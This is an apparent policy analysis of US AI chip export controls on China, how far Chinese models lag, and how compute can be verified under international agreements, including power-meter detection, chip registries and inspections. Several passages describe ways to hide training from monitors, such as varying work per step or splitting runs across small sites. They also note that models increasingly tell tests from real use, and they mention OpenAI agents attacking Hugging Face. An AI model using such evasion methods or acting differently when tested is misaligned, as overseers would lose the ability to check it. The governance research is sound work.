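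American law also applies to the foreign suppliers, because it covers many chips made abroad with American technology or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, set out checks for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), so that factories know whose chips they are making. A factory must presume that an unapproved designer's advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front company.

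### From the first ban to licensed sales

According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, slower chips designed to stay within the limits, and the 2023 rule restricted those too. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

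In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some model weights. It was the only one of these rules that could have limited the number of developers everywhere. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed it in November 2026.

US policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly in 2025. Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation* recounts that the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April. In July it allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25%. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

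A rule in the Federal Register (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on 15 January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences to export such chips to China, and now considers applications case by case. The rule sets a ceiling of 21,000 on a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP), its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200's TPP is about 16,000. An exporter may ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must keep unauthorised users from renting the chips.

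### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent time on them in data centres abroad, including in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. These four countries became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as the controls tightened, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). It was also unclear whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could buy chips outright. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that they needed a licence wherever they were, though Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether a gap had ever existed.

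BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts the rental of computing power. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. The rule exempts recommendation systems like those that online shops and social media use. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

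"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about a year to do the roughly 10²⁵ operations used to train DeepSeek's V4 Pro. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit in each of several unconnected data centres. These would be poorly suited to training one large model but useful for small experiments and for serving customers.

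It is too early to see what the rule has done. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also has legal weaknesses. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

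These controls don't restrict American developers, and for a newcomer in France or Japan, raising money is a bigger obstacle than getting BIS's permission. The controls affect which countries can have frontier developers much more than they affect the number of developers worldwide.

### Smuggled chips and China's share of compute

Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If so, China has a tenth of the two countries' combined total and less than a tenth of the world's. Any such figure is uncertain because nobody reports smuggled chips.

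The largest current allegation, reported by Business Today, is that a Chinese company called Shanghai Century Litong helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth $7.5 billion, into China. The public evidence is weaker. *Jensen Huang's exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained*, an article in the Iranian state-aligned Tehran Times, relays a report by The Information that a network of linked companies has helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in chip sales through Chinese companies since 2023. A sale through a Chinese company doesn't prove that the chips entered China, since the buyer may have installed them in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating. Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the affair, says its business is legitimate.

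If all 240,000 chips did reach China and each was about as fast as an H100, they would make up 1.5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or more than a third as much as SpaceXAI was using at the time. That is also far more than a developer needs to train one good model. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. At 40% of peak speed, a tenth of the allegedly smuggled chips could do 10²⁶ operations in four months.

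Export controls can't realistically stop a determined Chinese company from completing a large training run. They do more to limit the experiments the company can run beforehand and the number of customers it can serve afterwards. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that compute shortages leave researchers at Chinese companies less free to try new ideas, which is one reason those companies struggle to attract talent from the United States. She identifies advanced chips and memory as China's binding constraint.

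Export controls that fail to stop smuggling can still make chips more expensive. In October 2026, a Chinese military-linked university on the American blacklist bought two H200s for about $123,000, according to Business Today. That is around $61,500 each, roughly twice the average price implied by the Litong figures. This is weak evidence, since it is one small purchase and the price may have included other equipment.

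Beijing may now be restricting China's chip supply more than Washington is. According to the Tehran Times, Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large shipments to the mainland. That is two and a half times the number of chips allegedly smuggled.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The best test of export controls would be to compare China's capability lag with what it would have been without them. Nobody can observe the lag without controls, but several groups have measured the actual lag. Nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag of open-weight models is a reasonable stand-in for China's.

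*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. The table also lists two estimates by Epoch AI and those in *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests. CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro is taken from The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, and the estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The last row comes from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

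| Source | What it compares | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open and closed models, 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, from January 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, May 2026 | Nine tests, two of them private | 8 months |
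| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open and closed models | Its own analysis | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from when the lag is measured. Raschka counts back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a released closed model had scored at least as high. By this method, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Counting from 23 October, when Moonshot released the model without its weights, would give 52 days.

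Scores also rise in jumps as new models are released, so an open model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier closed one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to measure the lag in that case. Suppose an open model scores 50 in June, and the best closed models scored 48 in January and 54 in April. The open model is five months behind the closed model that scored just below it and two months behind the one that scored just above it. A straight line between the two closed scores reaches 50 in February, which makes the lag four months. Raschka's method uses the closed model at or above the open model's score, so it tends to give a short lag.

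Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* also tends to understate the lag, but for a different reason. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and measures the lag from the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better, so time when a closed model was only slightly ahead does not count. The average gap over the period was 8 points on Epoch AI's index, and the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so converting the gap directly into time would give a lag of about seven months instead of four.

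The choice of tests matters at least as much. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, and many public tests have become too easy to separate the best models. takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026) gives the scores behind CAISI's result. V4 Pro got 90% on a public test of graduate-level science, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 91%, and about 32% on one of the hacking tests, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 71%. The gap was widest on CAISI's two private tests, which outsiders cannot repeat. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but the analysis of 17 tests also found a longer lag on private tests than on public ones.

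Easy tests probably also explain the most optimistic claim about China, that its gap with the United States had "effectively closed". Stanford's 2026 AI Index reached this conclusion because Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). A lead that small can still represent months of work if the last few per cent are the hardest.

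A model's average lag can understate how far behind it is in dangerous abilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. But NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a large gap on a test in which models must build a working attack from a known software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 76% for the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20.

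All of these figures leave out unreleased models, so the true lag is longer if American developers hold much stronger ones privately.

The estimates also disagree about the trend. CAISI estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening, while Artificial Analysis' index shows it holding fairly steady. The UK institute's estimate of the gap for open models was six to ten months at the start of 2025 and is now four to seven months. Four years of changing controls have had no clear effect on these trends. The controls may do little, or they may have offset progress that would otherwise have closed the gap.

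### Cheaper training

A chip limit becomes less effective over time because reaching the same capability keeps getting cheaper. If a model costs $300 million to train and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds every year, matching it would cost $100 million after one year, $33 million after two and $11 million after three.

The latest figure suggests a slightly faster fall. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that output of GPT-4's quality cost about $20 per million tokens (small units of text) three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. That 50-fold fall is about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, the $300 million model would cost $6 million to train after three years. But Mozilla's figures are prices for using a model, which price wars and smaller models can reduce faster than training costs fall.

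Only part of the fall in cost comes from better chips. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If a country had only today's chips but benefited from every other improvement, its costs would fall 2.8-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold. Matching the $300 million model after three years would cost $13 million rather than $6 million. The country would reach the $6 million cost nine months later, so even a complete freeze on chip quality would only delay a given capability by months.

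The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how far behind the frontier a chip shortage leaves a developer. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year and everyone's stock of chips also triples, each developer's effective compute grows ninefold a year. A country with a ninth of America's compute would then be a year behind, and one with a third would be six months behind.

| China's compute compared with America's | Lag if compute alone decides |
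|---|---|
| One half | 4 months |
| One third | 6 months |
| One ninth | 12 months |
| One twenty-seventh | 18 months |

With a ninth of America's compute, China should be about a year behind, but most estimates put the lag at three to eight months. Chinese developers are evidently making up some of the difference by other means. American compute is also split among rival companies, which use much of it to serve customers. On the same assumptions, if China would have had three times as many chips without the controls, the controls add about six months to its lag. That is a substantial effect, but the estimate depends entirely on the assumptions.

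### Distillation, published weights and theft

Distillation is one of those other means. Less than a week after Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models illicitly. It hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, publicised a letter opposing restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI signed it a day later, and 235 companies had signed by the end of the week.

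American developers have little legal protection against distillation. It is unclear whether copyright covers a model's weights, so they complain that distillation breaks their terms of service. They can block suspicious accounts, but their business depends on selling their models' answers.

Distillation has limits as a way to catch up. A developer can copy only a model that it can query, so one that relied on distillation alone would always be behind. The copy also learns only from the answers the original model gives. The public versions of American models refuse many requests for help with hacking, which might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at building attacks than at general tasks.

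Limits on chip exports matter even less once a model's weights are published, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla suggests using 64 or more AI chips to run Kimi K3, and the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top on Artificial Analysis' index. But controls that may have missed 240,000 chips won't stop a well-funded group from getting 64. US rules don't cover the export of closed weights either, since BIS dropped that control when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

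Stealing a model could eliminate the lag immediately, but the thief would still need chips to run it, so chip controls would limit how many copies could work at once. If AI systems do most of the research by then, the number of copies may matter nearly as much as having the model.

### Chinese chips

Supporters of export controls worry most about developers getting chips from a Chinese supply chain that American law can't reach. In 2026, Z.ai published GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*. AI Central calls it the first competitive open-weight model of its class trained without any Nvidia hardware.

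One model doesn't show that Huawei can supply a whole industry. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips and software, and Beijing has to push them towards domestic suppliers. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can more easily tolerate inefficient chips. But Qian argues that electricity can't make up for the advanced chips and memory that China lacks. The controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines may matter more than the ban on finished chips, because they limit what Huawei can make.

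### China's own controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* explains.

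These rules could reduce the number of people with access to a capable model more than the American ones have. If Beijing refused licences for the strongest open-weight models, most of the world would lose its best source of them. Raschka found that in December the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November despite the draft. Simpler licensing suggests that Beijing wants such releases to continue, although it could still refuse a licence.

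### Whether the controls make AI safer

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, expects the November rule to "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible so that American companies would have time to slow down. BIS justifies the rule by citing the danger that embargoed countries will use AI for weapons, spying, hacking and disinformation. These are forms of misuse by states, so any reduction in accidents would be a side effect.

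Qian doubts that a larger lead would persuade the United States to slow down. On a visit to Washington, she asked people who wanted stricter controls how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the demand to get ahead first comes more from anxiety about China than from measurements, so a bigger lead won't satisfy it. Some people propose widening the lead by speeding up American AI, including by having AI improve itself, which a slowdown is supposed to delay.

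A shortage of chips might also make Chinese developers less careful. A company that can barely get enough chips to train its next model will find it harder to spare the 20% extra compute that monitoring like OpenAI's requires. There is no direct evidence that Chinese companies skip safety work for this reason, and they might use any additional chips to train larger models.

Restrictions on Chinese models, as opposed to chips, hinder defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, safeguards on closed American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help. The company used a Chinese GLM model instead, according to @IT.

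Export controls give the US and China another reason to distrust each other, but they have not stopped the two governments from talking. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* did not expect the smuggling scandal to derail the next round.

The objection about leverage is harder to answer. A threat to withhold new American chips is serious if they provide half of China's compute, but much weaker if Chinese chips provide 90% of it. In that case, the United States could offer much less in exchange for a safety agreement, and monitoring built into American chips would miss most of what Chinese developers were doing.

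Supporters of chip sales conclude that the United States should keep China dependent by selling it good hardware, but not the best. The H200 policy tested that idea, and Beijing responded by leaving the chips in Hong Kong. China seems determined to build its own supply chain whether or not the United States sells to it. If so, looser controls would give Chinese developers more compute now without preserving much American leverage later, and the controls on memory and chipmaking machines would determine how long China stays dependent.

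## Whether many developers can be monitored

Export controls can slow a developer down without revealing what it is doing. Enforcing a common rule requires finding out who is training a large model, what the model can do, how the company uses it internally, and whether the promised safeguards operate. Verification means checking, by technical or human means, that a party is doing what it promised.

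Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Most of the rest happens out of sight:

| What a monitor must learn | What outsiders can see | What requires access |
|---|---|---|
| Who is training a large model | Chip sales, large buildings, power use | What the chips are computing, and for whom |
| What the model can do | Answers from the public version | Unreleased models and versions without filters |
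| How the company uses it internally | Almost nothing, apart from leaks and the company's own reports | Usage logs and conversations with staff |
| Whether safeguards operate | Whether the public version refuses harmful requests | Protection of the weights, monitoring alerts and how staff respond to them |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing only public products would miss a model that a company or government uses only for hacking, propaganda or its own AI research. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers and give them a safer model. Even with full access, testers could miss dangerous abilities because, according to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

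Baker and colleagues divide monitoring into four checks: that developers' declarations about their computing are true, that the declared work complies with the rules, that declared data centres are not doing undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared data centres. A developer that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these. If three of the checks would each catch a violation 99% of the time and the other would do so 40% of the time, a sensible cheat will choose the weakest and face a 40% risk of being caught.

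### Counting chips and finding data centres

A chip registry would track every AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to installation in a known data centre. This needs little new technology, because few companies make the chips, their memory and the machines that produce them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that tracking new chips is technically feasible today. In the worst case, governments could halt production at the few factories involved.

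The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Tracing chips to an owner also doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

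Governments with access to sales records should do better. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Introducing Plan A*, a summary of its proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Out of 20.2 million chips, they would still miss about 300,000. If one project held all of those and they were as fast as H100s, it could do 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than that amount.

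A chip could also help prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This can narrow down which country the chip is in, but not which building, and anyone who extracts the chip's secret key could fake the answer from somewhere else.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of the sites with the time each would need to perform 10²⁵ operations, assuming its chips run at 40% of peak speed.

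| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What shows from above | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt limit comes from this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the limit applies only to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and can't completely rule out one of 100,000.

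A site too small for satellites to recognise could complete a training run as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro's within a year. A frontier run takes many times more compute and would be much harder to hide.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 megawatts distinguishes a data centre from most electricity customers, but not from smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size. A load of 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among millions of ordinary businesses.

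Researchers can learn more by combining sources. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI's staff match satellite images with building permits and other local legal documents. Even then, researchers looking at a picture of the building that Anthropic rents from xAI would link it to xAI. They also couldn't tell from the picture what Anthropic was doing there because, as Epoch AI notes, the same site can be used for experiments, training and serving customers.

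### Cloud records and power meters

Cloud providers already know who is paying for rented chips, how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Governments could require providers to check customers' identities and report large jobs, which would require new rules but no new hardware. A customer could try to avoid attention by splitting one large job into several small ones. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could probably detect this. Detection would be harder if the customer spread the job over several providers, because someone would have to combine their records. Cloud records also don't cover developers that own their chips.

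A power meter may be able to show whether a known data centre is training a model or serving customers. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Serving customers doesn't produce this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that can follow the cycle even when its timing drifts. The detector needs only two power readings a second, from a meter that an inspector could fit to the incoming cable without having to trust the operator.

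In simulations, the detector caught at least 96% of unconcealed training runs in a five-minute observation, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector, hiding the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small training experiments, an operator hiding a run needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model.

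These results are promising, but they come from simulated power data rather than a working data centre. Other machinery with a similar rhythm of power use can also set off the detector. If a monitor checked 1,000 innocent sites every day, a 0.1% error rate would produce about one false alarm a day, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

Sensors built into the chips give more detail. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used them to identify training with 98.2% accuracy overall. When an opponent disguised the hardest workloads, which the classifier had not been built to expect, accuracy was only 43% to 87%. The operator also controls the hardware that produces the readings. An external probe on the chip's power supply avoids that problem, but the work is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*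 (2026), for example, reports measurements from one type of chip, Nvidia's H200.

### Checking a declared training run

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model on certain data with a certain amount of compute. To let others check this, it can save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. A verifier then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and checks that the result matches the later copy. If the records for 1% of the intervals are false, checking 300 intervals gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

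The repeat run confirms that the declared run happened, but not that it was the only one. The verifier also has to check that the declared jobs add up to the computing the site could have done. If a data centre has 10,000 busy chips and its declarations account for 8,000, the other 2,000 need an explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and similar sensors for this check, but researchers still have to work out how to predict a job's power use and how to spot data designed to fool a verifier who repeats the run.

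Developers will also worry about exposing secrets, since a verifier needs the model's weights and code to repeat a run. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that both sides have inspected and that can run the checks without revealing the data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that doesn't need chips that both sides trust. Devices would record the data passing between machines, and verifiers would check it on computers with no outside connection.

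Some chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which runs an agreed program on encrypted data and releases only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could hack current versions. Cryptographic proofs could in principle give stronger guarantees, but *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking training runs, describes them as still costly and difficult to use for large models.

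Opinions differ on how soon monitoring will be feasible. *Introducing Plan A* puts the technology for monitoring declared data centres one to two years away. Baker and colleagues give no date, but say that a cheater could probably evade the technical methods until research and infrastructure improve substantially. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance*, a summary of the Oxford work, reports that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, but that others will need major investment.

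### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Methods that rely on people are available now. Inspectors can visit a declared site, count the chips, install cameras and interview staff. If they can't tell what some of the chips are doing, they can ask the operator to switch those chips off and then check that they stay off. This is crude, but it works whatever software the chips would have run. All of these methods require the owner or the government to let the inspectors in.

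Employees are the best source on internal use and safeguards, because they see what the company does with its models and whether anyone acts on warnings. A whistleblower programme needs a secure way to report, protection from retaliation and perhaps a reward. Its success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are to the company. If each of 200 people who know about a hidden project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. If AI did more of the research, fewer people would need to know about the project.

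Whistleblowing is also much riskier in a country that treats it as treason. Other governments would have to rely more on spying to monitor developers there. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' help.

### How the number of developers matters

If each hidden project has an independent 90% chance of detection, a monitor has an 81% chance of finding both of two projects but only a 35% chance of finding all ten of ten. To have an 81% chance of finding all ten, it would need about a 98% chance of detecting each one. A method that is adequate for monitoring two projects may therefore be inadequate for ten, because missing a single project may be enough to allow a catastrophe.

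But some developers may never start a hidden project. If each developer has a 10% chance of starting one, and the monitor finds 90% of them, each developer has a 1% chance of having an undetected project. The chance of at least one undetected project is then about 2% with two developers and about 10% with ten. The risk still rises almost in proportion to the number of developers, but it is much lower than if every developer had a hidden project.

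The number of projects matters less if detections aren't independent. For example, if one trick defeats the monitor everywhere, the monitor may find all the projects or none of them. Monitoring can also deter developers from cheating. Each developer faces the same 90% risk of getting caught however many others there are, so a severe enough penalty could deter ten developers as well as two.

How much work monitoring takes depends on who does it. If developers check one another, the number of pairs grows from one with two developers to 45 with ten. A shared inspectorate would have only ten developers to monitor, which is a strong reason to have one, but the developers would have to trust it with a great deal of sensitive information.

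Detection also has to come early enough for others to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have both paused AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months because it would have more chips. As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

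In Gan's example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures suggest that a field of closely matched developers would be harder to police than a leader and a distant follower, but they follow from assumed inputs, and the model includes only two countries.

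### Few sites and few suppliers

The main objection to this arithmetic is that monitors may be able to watch the chip supply and the data centres instead of companies. At most about 1,300 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, if the estimate is right, and many of them have nothing to do with AI. A dozen suppliers make the critical parts. If ten developers rent their chips from three cloud providers, inspectors can begin with those three providers.

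On this view, a new developer that rents space in a monitored data centre adds very little monitoring work, while an existing developer that moves its chips from one large site to twenty small ones adds a lot. However, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the number of parties to matter if a violation comes to require less compute, because more of them could then break the rules and enforcement would cost more.

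The objection is convincing for the question of who is training a large model. It is much weaker for the other three questions, which are what a model can do, how the company uses it and whether its safeguards work. To answer those, somebody has to examine each developer's models, logs and staff separately, even when two developers share a data centre.

### Ways around compute monitoring

Training is easier to hide when it needs less compute. Suppose a dangerous model takes a month to train on 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the compute needed falls by two-thirds a year. Training it in a month would take about 3,300 H100-equivalents after one year and about 1,100 after two. Satellites could easily find a site big enough for this today, but the site needed would soon be hard to tell from a hospital. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for hidden data centres to stop working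 before chip registries and inspections of known sites do.

Baker and colleagues accept that monitoring can't keep any ability out of reach forever. They think it should focus on the newest models, so that society can prepare before the same abilities become cheap. Falling costs weaken this kind of monitoring less, because the largest training runs will still need large sites.

A developer could also split a training run that needs 10,000 chips across twenty sites with 500 chips each, and each site would use only half a megawatt. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that better methods of distributed training may make it unsafe to exempt data centres with a few hundred or a few thousand chips. Including these data centres would make monitoring a much larger and more intrusive task. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI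 Research* (2026) raises the possibility of banning research into such training methods, but enforcing a ban would require monitoring researchers as well as chips.

Distributed training is still less convenient than training at one site, and using more sites means more people who might reveal it. Home computers are an unlikely alternative for now. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government would need about 5–10% of the world's computers, far too many to recruit in secret.

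Once a developer has published a model's weights, monitoring large training runs does nothing to stop misuse. A few dozen chips can run even a very large model and train it further. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban additional training beyond 10²³ operations. At 40% of peak speed, 64 H100s, which would fit in an ordinary office building, could reach that limit in about six weeks. A monitor would have to test the model before publication, while the developer still has the only copy.

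Internal use is the most serious monitoring gap for loss-of-control risk. A company could train a model openly, declare it correctly and then set thousands of copies to work on AI research. Its power use would look much the same as if the copies were serving customers. Scher and Thiergart also expect that a state in control of a data centre could make training harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Monitors can use chip records to measure how much computing a company did, but they can learn what it was for only from logs and staff.

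### Legal powers and staff

The European Union has much stronger inspection powers than California or New York. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. The Commission can also ask for access to the source code. If a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can restrict the model's sale in the EU and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could inspect a model that a company does not release.

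California relies mainly on companies' own reports. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not give officials a general right to enter a company's premises or test its unreleased models. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies mostly on disclosure, though it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

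Companies' reports on their internal use of AI are valuable because outsiders can see so little of it. But a company that hides a problem from its own staff will probably leave it out of its report too. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

The US government can block a model without an inspection law. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. It describes the administration as restricting and releasing models with few rules and little transparency. This power is of limited use against models that officials don't know exist.

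Regulators also need qualified staff. If each developer required a full-time team the size of Apollo Research's six-person team at OpenAI all year, a regulator would need 18 specialists for three developers and 60 for ten. The Commission's AI Office had roughly 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and testing frontier models was only one of their tasks. Sixty specialists would cost very little compared with what the companies spend on compute. Hiring them would be harder, because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more.

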